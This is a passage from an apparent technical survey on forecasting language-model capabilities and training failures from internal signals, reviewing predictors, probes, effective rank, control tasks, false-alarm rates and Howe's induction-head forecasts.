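The best of the designs is a small transformer, called a submodel, that runs alongside the large one. Its state at layer *k* is

$$Z^{(k)} = \text{Decoder}^{(k)}\left(Z^{(k-1)} + W^{(k)}H^{(k)}\right)$$

where $H^{(k)}$ holds the large model's hidden states at that layer and $W^{(k)}$ converts them to the predictor's smaller size. A final step turns the last layer's state at the end of the question into a number between 0 and 1.

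Liu and colleagues compared four predictors on a checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, using six benchmarks. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a predictor ranks a random question the model solves at least half the time above a random question it solves less often. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predictor | How it works | Average AUROC | Average squared error |
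|---|---|---|---|
| Loss fit | Linear regression on the model's loss on the question | 0.58 | 0.150 |
| Linear probe | Linear regression on the hidden states of each layer, averaged | 0.58 | 0.142 |
| LoRA probe | Small trainable additions to the model's own weights | 0.68 | 0.134 |
| Submodel | Small transformer that reads every layer | 0.79 | 0.105 |

The submodel's AUROC ranged from 0.67 on MMLU to 0.92 on HumanEval. The HumanEval result comes from only 64 test questions, and the paper gives no error bars. If the model usually solved 32 of those questions and usually failed the other 32, the standard error of that AUROC would be about 0.04.

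The loss fit is a weak baseline because it uses the loss on the question, which mostly measures how predictable the question's wording is. Heineman and colleagues had already obtained much better results using the loss on correct answers.

### Ranking questions is easier than tracking a score

The submodel's AUROC fell only slightly as training continued. A submodel trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the final one. A submodel trained at step 1,400,000 reached 0.78 on the final checkpoint. The AUROC of the LoRA probe from step 200,000 dropped from 0.67 to 0.57. Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between hidden states and correct answers hardly depends on the model's particular weights.

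But the submodel may only have learned which questions are hard. Suppose a model solves one question 60% of the time and another 10% of the time, and later improves to 90% and 40%. A predictor that always outputs 60% and 10% ranks the questions correctly at both checkpoints but misses the 30-point gain. To find out how much the hidden states add, researchers could compare the submodel with a predictor that sees only the question text. None of the three methods it is compared with in the table is limited to the question text.

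Results on another model, Apertus-8B, show that a predictor's ranking can degrade less than its estimates as training continues. From step 400,000 to the end of training, the AUROC of a predictor trained at the earlier step fell only from 0.78 to 0.74, while its squared error rose from 0.080 to 0.138. A predictor trained on the final checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so about half of the increase came from using the older predictor.

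The difference was larger when Liu and colleagues deliberately damaged an OLMo 3 checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights:

| Checkpoint | Real average score | Predicted average score |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| Less noise | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| More noise | 29.2% | 45.6% |

The predicted score fell only about 30% as much as the real one. With more noise, the prediction was 16 points too high, yet the AUROC was still 0.76. Liu and colleagues suggest using the predictor as a low-compute warning of serious damage, and the results support that use, but not using it to measure small improvements. If gains shrank in the same proportion, a 3-point improvement would look like about one point.

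### What the speed is worth

Once trained, the predictor evaluates a checkpoint in about 3 minutes, compared with 47 minutes for the full test. But collecting the labels took 5.9 hours and training the predictor another 2.5, so it saves time overall only from the twelfth checkpoint. For the version of OLMo 3 that reasons at length, the predictor was 232 times faster than the full test, but collecting the labels took 112 hours. Retraining the predictor to keep its estimates accurate would take additional time.

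A developer could also save time by testing the model on fewer questions. Testing 2% of the questions at each of 50 checkpoints takes about as long as using the predictor. On MMLU, the predictor's estimate of the full score was off by 1.6 points, while the small test's was off by 3.2. However, a developer would normally use the same 2% at every checkpoint, so much of that error would cancel when comparing two checkpoints. The small test would also measure the model's actual answers, so it could show a change that the predictor misses.

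### The predictor inherits the benchmark's faults

The more basic problem is that the predictor's labels are benchmark results, so it learns the errors in them. Suppose a third of the test questions leaked before the developer collected the labels. The model solves them from memory, so the predictor learns to predict success on them, and its predicted score is inflated like the real one. If the answer key is wrong, the predictor learns to predict failure on questions that the model answers correctly.

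Benchmark saturation also limits the predictor. If the model already solves nearly every question, nearly all the labels are close to 1, and the predictor can't learn what distinguishes a good model from a better one. The hidden states may contain information about harder problems, but the predictor doesn't learn to use it from these labels. The method makes benchmark scores easier to obtain, but it doesn't measure capability independently of the benchmark.

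Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could train the predictor on the same questions they use for testing. They would accept overfitting to those questions as long as the predictor still worked on later checkpoints. That makes sense if the aim is to reproduce a benchmark score quickly, but it ties the predictor even more closely to the benchmark.

A leak after the developer has trained the predictor might be easier to spot. If the real score jumped while the predicted one stayed flat, the developer would have reason to look for leaked questions. But the predictor also underestimates real changes, so the gap could just as well mean that the model had improved. Liu and colleagues did not test this case.

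### Training on one task and predicting another

A predictor could avoid a benchmark's faults if it was trained on reliable questions of one kind and still worked on other kinds. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven question sets. On each set, they trained a linear probe to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, using the hidden state at the end of the answer. The probes transferred between sets of general factual questions, but much less well to or from biology and mathematics.

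Probes trained on six sets and tested on the seventh again did much worse than probes trained on the seventh set itself. A single probe trained on all seven did nearly as well as probes trained on each set separately. One probe can therefore cover several tasks, but it needs labels from each, so it still depends on benchmarks.

Azizian and colleagues say the probes transfer poorly because they rely on nearly orthogonal directions. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so some pairs may still overlap considerably. Probes with more similar directions did transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

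Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Circe*, report even worse transfer. They applied two existing supervised methods, ITI and MIND, to answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct on four benchmarks. The AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.58, close to guessing. Their own method, also called Circe, reached 0.63 to 0.80 without training a classifier. It combines measures of how well the updates in different layers line up, how far the hidden state moves and turns from layer to layer, and how much probability the model assigned to its own answer.

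This comparison favours Circe because ITI was trained on ready-made answers to questions about common misconceptions, and MIND on automatically labelled Wikipedia text, neither of which resembles the mathematics problems in the test. Azizian and colleagues' experiment is fairer because it includes closely related tasks. But ITI also scored only 0.48 on the same questions it was trained on when it was tested on the model's own answers instead of ready-made ones, so even a change in who wrote the answers can apparently make a probe useless.

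Circe also needs some labels. Miao and colleagues used a fifth of each benchmark's questions, with known answers, to set the weight of each measure. The measure of how well layers line up got 76% of the weight on knowledge questions and 7% on reasoning questions, so the best mix also depends on the task. They compared answers from finished models, so their results don't show whether a rise in the average Circe score during training would mean that more answers were right.

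### Profiles that need no labels

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, avoid labels altogether. They run a model on 100 texts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and compute three quantities from text openings of 20 to 150 tokens:

- The entropy floor is the model's uncertainty about the next token at the length where it is most certain on average.
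- Effective rank here covers the last layer's hidden states, as a share of the maximum possible.
- The participation ratio measures how evenly the variance of the same hidden states is spread over their directions.

If $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_K$ are the variances along the *K* directions, the participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{K}\,\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

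The participation ratio, as a fraction of its maximum, equals 1 if all the variances are the same. With variances of 16, 4, 1 and 1, it is 0.44, while the effective rank is 0.57 of its maximum. The participation ratio is lower because squaring the variances gives more weight to the direction with the largest variance.

The study covers eight finished models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. All three quantities tended to be lower in models with higher scores on three benchmarks. The nine correlations ranged from −0.32 to −0.75, but only one was statistically significant, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

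Chakraborty and colleagues take the imperfect correlation as a sign that the profile contains information that benchmarks miss. They may be right, but a quantity that had little to do with capability could produce the same pattern. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the profile measures capability, because the benchmark scores may themselves be distorted. Testing the profile therefore requires tasks whose results we have other reasons to trust.

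Chakraborty and colleagues wrote two such tasks. In the first, the model reads an ambiguous phrase and a hint, then chooses the right meaning. Models with lower entropy floors did better (correlation −0.79). The evidence is fragile because the test has only 20 different questions, each asked five times. The correlation also varied from −0.44 to −0.87 when they changed the lengths of text used to compute the entropy.

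In the second task, which is to continue a pattern of symbols, scores correlated negatively with participation ratio (−0.79) and effective rank (−0.71). But the scoring ignores the order of the symbols, so "DDY" gets full marks when the correct answer is "DYD". The researchers also designed both tasks around the quantities in the profile, so a correlation between the profile and these scores is weaker evidence of general capability than a correlation with scores on an independent test.

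On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.80 with the entropy floor. Controlling for model size weakened the correlation to −0.29, which was no longer significant. Larger models tend to have lower entropy floors and do better on tests, so much of the original correlation may reflect size. The participation ratio and effective rank depend less on size, so their link with the pattern task is harder to attribute to it.

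Comparing successive checkpoints from the same training run would avoid this problem, because a model's size doesn't ordinarily change during training, but the study doesn't include any such comparisons. As with loss, the texts used for the measurement could have leaked into the training data.

### Predicting failed runs

Predicting whether a training run will fail is a narrower aim, but it has a clear outcome to check against. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained 23,788 small image classifiers for up to 15 passes through the data. They counted a run as failed if its loss stopped being a valid number or its final accuracy was below a preset minimum, such as 45% for one type of network on the CIFAR-10 image collection.

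The predictor used each run's settings and four measurements from its first five passes through the training data: the loss, the training accuracy, how consistently the gradients pointed in one direction, and how much the weights had grown. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 for all six combinations of network and image dataset. In the CIFAR-10 example, it missed 19 of 289 failures and wrongly flagged about 12 of 493 successful runs.

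Most of this accuracy didn't depend on internal signals. Adding the gradient and weight measurements to the loss and accuracy curves always raised the AUROC, but only by 0.002 to 0.021. The failures were also often obvious early. In the same example, the predictor did about as well after one pass as after five.

Naik and colleagues also trained predictors to forecast final accuracy and tested them on new data. A predictor trained on CIFAR-10 runs was off by an average of 31 points on runs that used pictures of clothing. But a predictor transferred in the same way separated the better half of those runs from the worse half with an AUROC of 0.92. As with Liu and colleagues' submodel, the ranking was informative even though the estimates were inaccurate.

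Naik and colleagues did not test language models, and they advise against stopping runs automatically. Results from language models are less encouraging. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues gave forecasting methods the first 20% of each of 682 public training runs, and no method reliably identified failing runs in advance. The methods had training curves, settings, descriptions and code but no internal signals, which might have helped.

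Evidence on those signals in large runs is mixed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes the training of models with up to 375 billion weights, reports that the overall size of the gradient gave little warning of sudden jumps in the loss. It rose just before them, but so late that the rise may have been part of the jump. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an earlier warning in a run with a deliberately introduced fault. Its monitors detected a change in the structure of the weight updates about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the loss and the size of the gradient were still falling.

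## Tests of the internal signals themselves: confounding, false alarms and lead time

A failed training run eventually shows up in the loss, so researchers can check whether an early warning was right. Checking whether an internal signal indicates capability is harder. Researchers have to compare the signal with another measure of capability, usually a benchmark score, but developers want the signal because those scores can be wrong. Psychologists who design tests call this kind of difficulty the criterion problem.

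### Checking a signal against a faulty score

The signal that agrees best with a benchmark may not be the one that best tracks capability. Suppose some test questions have leaked, so the score's correlation with capability across a set of checkpoints is only 0.7. Signal A has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, and its errors are unrelated to the benchmark's, so its expected correlation with the score is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. Signal B matches the score perfectly, even when the score rises because the model has memorised leaked questions, so its correlation with capability is also only 0.7. A developer who judged both signals by the benchmark would prefer B. A predictor trained on benchmark results, like Liu and colleagues', is designed to behave like signal B.

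Researchers can avoid the problem on tasks where they know exactly what a network has learned. In modular addition, for example, they can test every possible question and work out how the trained circuit computes its answers. Nobody can do this for programming or biology, and a signal that works for arithmetic may not work in those domains.

Newly written, private tests more directly measure the skills developers care about. They are expensive and soon stop being new, but researchers need them only to validate the internal signal. Researchers could compare the signal with scores on fresh questions at a dozen checkpoints and use the signal alone in between, as long as they repeat the comparison when the training method changes.

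Researchers can also test a signal by intervening in training. If they plant benchmark questions in the training data, the benchmark score should rise, but a signal of general capability should hardly move. The paired Hubble models, which differ only in their planted material, would suit this test. Another test is to remove whatever a model needs to learn a skill and check that the signal does not appear.

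### Correlation with training time

A high correlation over a single run is weak evidence that a signal is related to capability. If accuracy rises at every checkpoint, any quantity that also rises throughout the run, such as the total electricity used, has a rank correlation of exactly 1 with accuracy.

Comparing changes between checkpoints is more informative than comparing levels. Suppose accuracy at five checkpoints is 20%, 35%, 45%, 52% and 56%, while a signal goes from 1.0 to 1.1, 3.0, 3.2 and 5.0. Both rise at every checkpoint, so their rank correlation is 1. But accuracy rose by 15, 10, 7 and 4 points, and the signal by 0.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 1.8. The rank correlation between these changes is −0.4, because the signal moved least when accuracy improved most. Four changes are too few to establish anything, and changes are noisier than levels, so a real test needs many checkpoints.

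Comparing several runs at the same training step is better still, because it rules out time as an explanation for the differences between them. Training settings can still explain those differences. A larger batch, for instance, might raise both the signal and the model's accuracy without one affecting the other.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers met this problem earlier when predicting how well image classifiers would do on new pictures. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. Each measure was supposed to rise with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new images and on its training images. In the main experiment, they varied seven settings, such as depth, batch size and learning rate, with three values each, giving 2,187 combinations.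 They trained the networks to about the same training loss, because differences in loss could otherwise have predicted the gap.

The study used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. To show how misleading a single overall figure can be, it considered an imaginary measure that detects only a network's depth and guesses when two networks are equally deep. This measure would have a correlation of 0.362 across all the networks, but only 0.11 if the correlation were calculated by changing one setting at a time and averaging the results over the seven settings.

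Some real measures did worse than this imaginary one. A measure based on the largest singular values of the weights was derived from a mathematical bound on the generalisation gap, but it usually ranked networks in the wrong order, with an overall correlation of −0.537. Measures of sharpness, or how easily small changes to the weights raise the loss, did best. One version had a correlation of 0.484 overall and 0.516 with one setting changed at a time. This is mildly encouraging for the local learning coefficient, which also depends on how the loss responds to changes in the weights.

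A measure's average performance can still hide failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, compared 24 generalization measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks. They changed one setting at a time and trained ten networks with each value. For every measure, they found at least one change whose effect on generalization it predicted in the wrong direction in every comparison. They discarded changes whose effect was too small to distinguish from noise, which left only 328 of 4,000 changes in network width.

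Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst prediction. That standard is stricter than a developer needs when monitoring a single run, because the model's depth and width normally stay the same. But the learning rate usually changes during training, and the batch size and data mix sometimes do too, so a signal has to remain reliable through those changes.

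Some internal measures can change greatly while performance on new data barely moves. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing and tracked the path norm, which measures the size of the weights along all routes from input to output. With small training sets, reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from around 0.1 to at least 100,000, while test error hardly changed. In one run, the norm rose about a hundredfold and was still rising after the network had fitted every training example. A developer might have taken this for progress, although performance on new images stayed about the same.

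### Effective rank and training settings

Kulkarni and colleagues did a similar check of effective rank on their 108 small language models. They measured how it correlated with the models' loss on ordinary text, with and without adjusting for differences in training. A negative correlation means that models with higher effective rank tended to have lower loss.

| Adjustment | Rank of the unembedding matrix | Rank of the hidden states |
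|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | 0.77 |
| Model size and training tokens, by linear regression | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| All training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |

A higher effective rank is associated with better performance in the unembedding matrix and worse performance in the hidden states, but both associations are weak after adjusting for all training settings. Adding the hidden states' effective rank to a prediction based on model size, compute and training tokens explained less than 1% more of the variation in loss.

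The adjusted figures are somewhat uncertain. For the unembedding matrix, the paper gives −0.13 in one place and −0.26 in another for what appears to be the same analysis. The correlations barely weakened when the adjustment used a standard formula for how loss falls with model size and data instead of linear regression. Among the 18 largest models, with 75 million weights each, the adjusted correlation was −0.48 and statistically significant, so effective rank may matter more in larger models.

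Adjusting for settings can also remove a real effect. If larger batches improved a model by raising its effective rank, adjusting for batch size would hide the effect of rank. But the developer already knows the batch size, so a signal is useful only if it adds information beyond it.

Changes in the learning rate can also mislead a developer who compares checkpoints within one run. When Kulkarni and colleagues kept the learning rate higher at the end of training, the models had a higher loss, the effective rank of their unembedding matrices rose, and that of their hidden states fell. A change in either rank late in a run could therefore come from the learning-rate schedule.

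In another case, effective rank may have revealed a difference between models that a benchmark did not. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports that small models pretrained with higher learning rates had a higher effective rank but about the same MMLU scores, and were more accurate than the others after midtraining. The paper suggests that the higher-rank models had learned more useful internal representations. But ranking the models by learning rate alone would have given the same order, and the learning rate could have caused both the higher rank and the later accuracy.

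To rule out this explanation, researchers can train models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) does this with 25 versions of BERT, an older language model. It correlates the structure of their hidden states at the end of pretraining with their accuracy after fine-tuning, and reports that measures of this structure can predict later performance. With 25 models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant, and testing several measures makes it more likely that one will pass by chance.

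### Control tasks for probes

Probes need a different check, because a probe can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained new probes to predict those tags, which a probe can do only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

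A linear probe got 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the random task, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and left tagging accuracy almost unchanged.

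Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify words. Similarly, if words became easier to identify from one checkpoint to the next, a probe's accuracy could rise even though the model had learned nothing new about grammar.

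*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes, but low selectivity can be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses a trained prompt to read information out of a model. The probe scored 74.5% on the random tags, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech, although other experiments in the paper indicated that it was the most selective probe tested. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone, since the model's representations may also help.

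A control task has to match the shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for another.

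With a signal tracked during training, the equivalent shortcut is for the predictor to rely on the training step. To test for this, researchers could shuffle the results among questions within each checkpoint. If a predictor trained on the shuffled results did as well as the original, the original would have learned only that models solve more questions as training continues.

### Forecasting induction heads

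In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested an internal signal as a forecast of induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in a text, and measured the signal's lead time and false-alarm rate.

Induction heads depend on previous-token heads in an earlier layer, so a model with a single layer can't build the circuit. Hoogland and colleagues saw the previous-token heads form first, so those heads are a natural precursor to induction heads.

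Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. A run counted as having learned induction when its advantage from copying reached 2 nats (making the repeated tokens about 7.4 times more probable) in two tests in a row. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10.

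Across 30 runs with the same settings, the step at which the alarm went off had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the step at which the model learned induction. The alarm went off a median of 975 steps before the model learned induction, or about 15% of the time it took to learn. Different settings can't explain the correlation because the runs had none, and a shared upward trend can't explain it because the correlation compares the timing of separate runs.

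The training loss gave the same correlation of 0.977 when Howe chose the best threshold for it afterwards. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it crossed the threshold 25 steps after the model had learned induction, so the loss was detecting the change while it happened. Howe had planned to compare the two signals by correlation alone and reports that this was a mistake, since correlation doesn't measure how much warning a signal gives.

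Howe then used 15 of the runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the other 15 all learned induction within their windows. The times at which the 30 runs learned induction spanned 1,750 steps, so the forecast removed most of the uncertainty about timing.

Howe ran the next tests blind, publishing the exact rule before training new models and scoring it once. The window was right for all ten runs of a wider model trained on text with less repetition, and for nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. Howe registered these plans in the project's own public repository, not with an independent organisation, but anyone can inspect the order of the entries.

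### Runs in which the capability cannot form

A developer also needs to know how often the signal appears in models that never develop the capability. Public checkpoints are little help, because every model in a family may develop it. Howe found the precursor before induction in five Pythia and two OLMo training runs. In OLMo 2, for example, the previous-token score was 0.22 after a billion training tokens, when copying did not yet give an advantage. But all five Pythia models acquired induction at around 2.1 billion tokens, so they cannot be used to measure the false alarm rate and offer almost no differences in timing to predict.

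Howe therefore trained models that couldn't learn induction. Ten were trained on the same artificial language without repeated passages, and five had only one layer. None of the models set off the alarm.

Howe had expected false alarms from the models without repetition but found none, and traced this partly to the choice of language. In this language, the current token was enough to predict the next one, so looking at the previous token helped the models only when passages repeated.

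Howe then designed a language in which the previous token helped predict the next one even without repetition. The precursor now set off a false alarm in all ten blocked runs. A combined alarm, which also required an early improvement in copying at the same checkpoint, gave none. It ranked the ten runs that did learn induction in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The improvement in copying wasn't reliable alone either, because it briefly gave a false signal in two of those ten runs.

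Half of the successful alarm was therefore an ordinary test of behaviour. The internal signal made that test more useful but couldn't replace it. The experiment also shows why developers need to test Billa's collapse in effective rank on blocked runs before they can use it as a warning.

### Changes that broke the forecasts

Halving the learning rate made the gap between the precursor and induction 2.27 times longer, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times longer, so a forecast of 975 steps would have been far too early in both cases. Howe then found in 80 runs that the alarm typically came 84% of the way to induction, whatever the settings. The revised rule multiplies the step of the alarm by 1.11 and 1.36 to get the start and end of the forecast window. It was right for all five runs in a new blind test at another learning rate.

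This rule is much less precise. If the alarm goes off at step 5,400, the window runs from about step 5,990 to step 7,340. That is 4.5 times as wide as the original window and covers more than three quarters of the range seen across the first 30 runs. Howe has no tested explanation for the 84% figure, so it may not hold for other capabilities or larger models.

Howe's earlier experiments, on 466 runs with delayed generalisation, had more failures. They covered modular arithmetic and handwritten digits, and thresholds fitted to one kind of task didn't work on the other. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps in ordinary runs. Its lead fell sharply when Howe changed the training method in ways that altered how long generalisation took. These changes disrupted the features that had prevented false alarms.

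In one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5%. Runs that had learned the relevant structure but were blocked from generalising looked more promising than successful runs did before they generalised.

The most attractive signal also failed. It used the spectrum of the hidden states and needed no correct answers, so errors in an answer key would not have affected it. It initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a follow-up test planned in advance, it gave false alarms on new blocked runs. Howe found that it was mostly detecting changes to the training method, which had affected both the signal and the time of generalisation. Jiang and colleagues had warned about this kind of common cause.

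### How many false alarms remain possible

Across all the language model experiments, Howe counts no false alarms in 33 blocked runs when using the right alarm for each language. This doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each blocked run had a chance *p* of setting off the alarm, the chance of seeing none in 33 independent runs would be (1 − *p*)³³. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

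$$(1-p)^{33} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.087$$

The true false-alarm rate could therefore be almost 9%. For the combined alarm in the harder language, which Howe tested on ten blocked runs, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 26%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299 blocked runs without a false alarm.

A false alarm rate of 9% could be a serious problem for a developer who watches for many capabilities at once. Suppose the developer watches for 100, and five will appear during a run. Even if the alarm catches all five, it would also give eight or nine false alarms, so most of the alarms would be wrong.

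These calculations also assume that the blocked runs resemble the runs in which developers would use the alarm. Howe studied only one capability and made all the timing forecasts with two-layer models and artificial languages. A company training a leading model usually has one full-scale run and no blocked version to compare it with. Most capabilities that worry developers have no known precursor. But Howe did all the work on one consumer graphics card, so other researchers could cheaply repeat it and extend it to other small circuits.

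### Optimising the signal

A developer who trusts a signal may start to train for it, or choose settings and checkpoints that raise it. Some signals can rise without any change in what the model does. Suppose a model's outputs are the product *HW* of its hidden states *H* and its output weights *W*. For any invertible matrix *M*,

$$(HM)(M^{-1}W) = HW$$

If *H* has singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, a suitable *M* makes them all 2. This raises effective rank from 3.4 to its maximum of 4 without changing any output. Zhang and Louis proved a related result for networks whose outputs don't depend on the overall scale of their weights. With a suitable schedule of rising learning rates, the weights can grow by orders of magnitude while the network's outputs at every step exactly match those of an ordinary run.

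Evidence from real training is mixed. Zhang and Louis note that training networks to have low sharpness typically improves their accuracy. Cui and colleagues also raised scores, including on newer problems, in their experiments with policy entropy. But Kulkarni and colleagues cite work in which spreading a model's representations more evenly often brought no statistically significant gain. They advise developers to tune ordinary settings such as batch size instead of training for effective rank. They also warn against stopping a run because its rank is falling, since some of their best models had a fairly low rank.

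If optimising a signal fails to improve a model, the signal could still be a good indicator when nobody is training for it. Jiang and colleagues point out that adding a signal to the training objective can make the objective harder to optimise, so the signal itself may not improve. Ordinary training may also already push the signal in the desired direction, which leaves little to gain from adding it.

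Howe's results on the harder language come close to showing what would happen if developers trained for the induction precursor. Training on that language rewarded models for attending to the previous token, whether or not they could learn induction. All ten blocked models raised their previous-token score above the alarm threshold, and none learned induction.
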